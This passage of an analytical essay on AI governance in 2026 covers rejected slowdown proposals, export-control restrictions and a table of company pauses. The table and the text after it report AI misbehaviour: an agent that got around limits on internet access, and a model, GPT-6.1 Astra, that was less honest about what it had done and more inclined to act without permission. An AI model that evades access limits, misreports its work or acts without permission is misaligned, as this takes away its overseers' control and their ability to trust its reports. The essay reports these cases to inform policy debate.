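President Donald Trump rejected the slowdown that Amodei proposed in September. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and reports that China's leadership also dismissed the proposal, as part of a "Cold War playbook". Trump's remark is about the consequences of falling behind, so it is compatible with a wide range of beliefs about how dangerous AI is. In Shulman's example of a race against a hostile government, racing was the better choice under the invented numbers at any accident risk below 20%.

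The US government had already restricted several models that year for narrower reasons. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, after officials decided that its capabilities resembled those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. Officials could justify these steps by citing the models' capabilities, without taking a position on the risk of extinction.

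In late September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and he praises the White House for setting up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents. These measures give officials more information without requiring anyone to slow down, which may be why a government that opposes a slowdown could accept them.

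### How long the pauses lasted

| When in 2026 | What led to it | What happened | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| By July | Unexpected failures in a model for long tasks | OpenAI paused internal access | Until it had added new tests and monitoring |
| August | The Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
| August | The same | OpenAI held back its largest training run | Until 28 August |
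| September | An agent got around limits on internet access | OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models | 11 days |
| September | Poor results in alignment tests | OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent for that version |
| November | A decision to adopt a higher safety standard | Anthropic delayed training its next model | At least six weeks |

The 11-day figure comes from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to act without permission. OpenAI still hoped to build later models from the same base.

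Anthropic's delay is the exception to the pattern of companies reacting to incidents and tests. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei didn't attribute it to any specific incident or concern. He called the six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said he would extend it if safety work hadn't progressed enough by January. The delay may have been easier to accept because OpenAI had recently held back a model too. Investors evidently didn't treat it as a disaster, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed to the rise.

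A five-year halt would be about 43 times as long as Anthropic's six-week delay. If the losses from a halt grew in proportion to its length and both halts removed the same share of the risk, someone who would accept six weeks at any risk above 0.5% would accept five years only at a risk above about 22%. A longer halt should remove more of the risk, which would lower that threshold, but the losses might grow faster than its length as rivals caught up. The pauses of 2026 are therefore good evidence that companies will accept short delays without agreeing on P(doom), but they provide little evidence about whether anyone would accept a long one without that agreement.

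Waiting for a trigger is also risky if the first serious failure can't be corrected, a case the short pauses couldn't test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that the company's existing evaluations had missed the failures that led it to suspend access to the long-running model. OpenAI discovered them during limited use, when it could still withdraw the model and write better tests. If Yudkowsky is right that nobody would get this chance with a superintelligence, governments would have to act before any incident or test result forced them to, and they would need some other reason to believe that the danger was large enough to justify acting.
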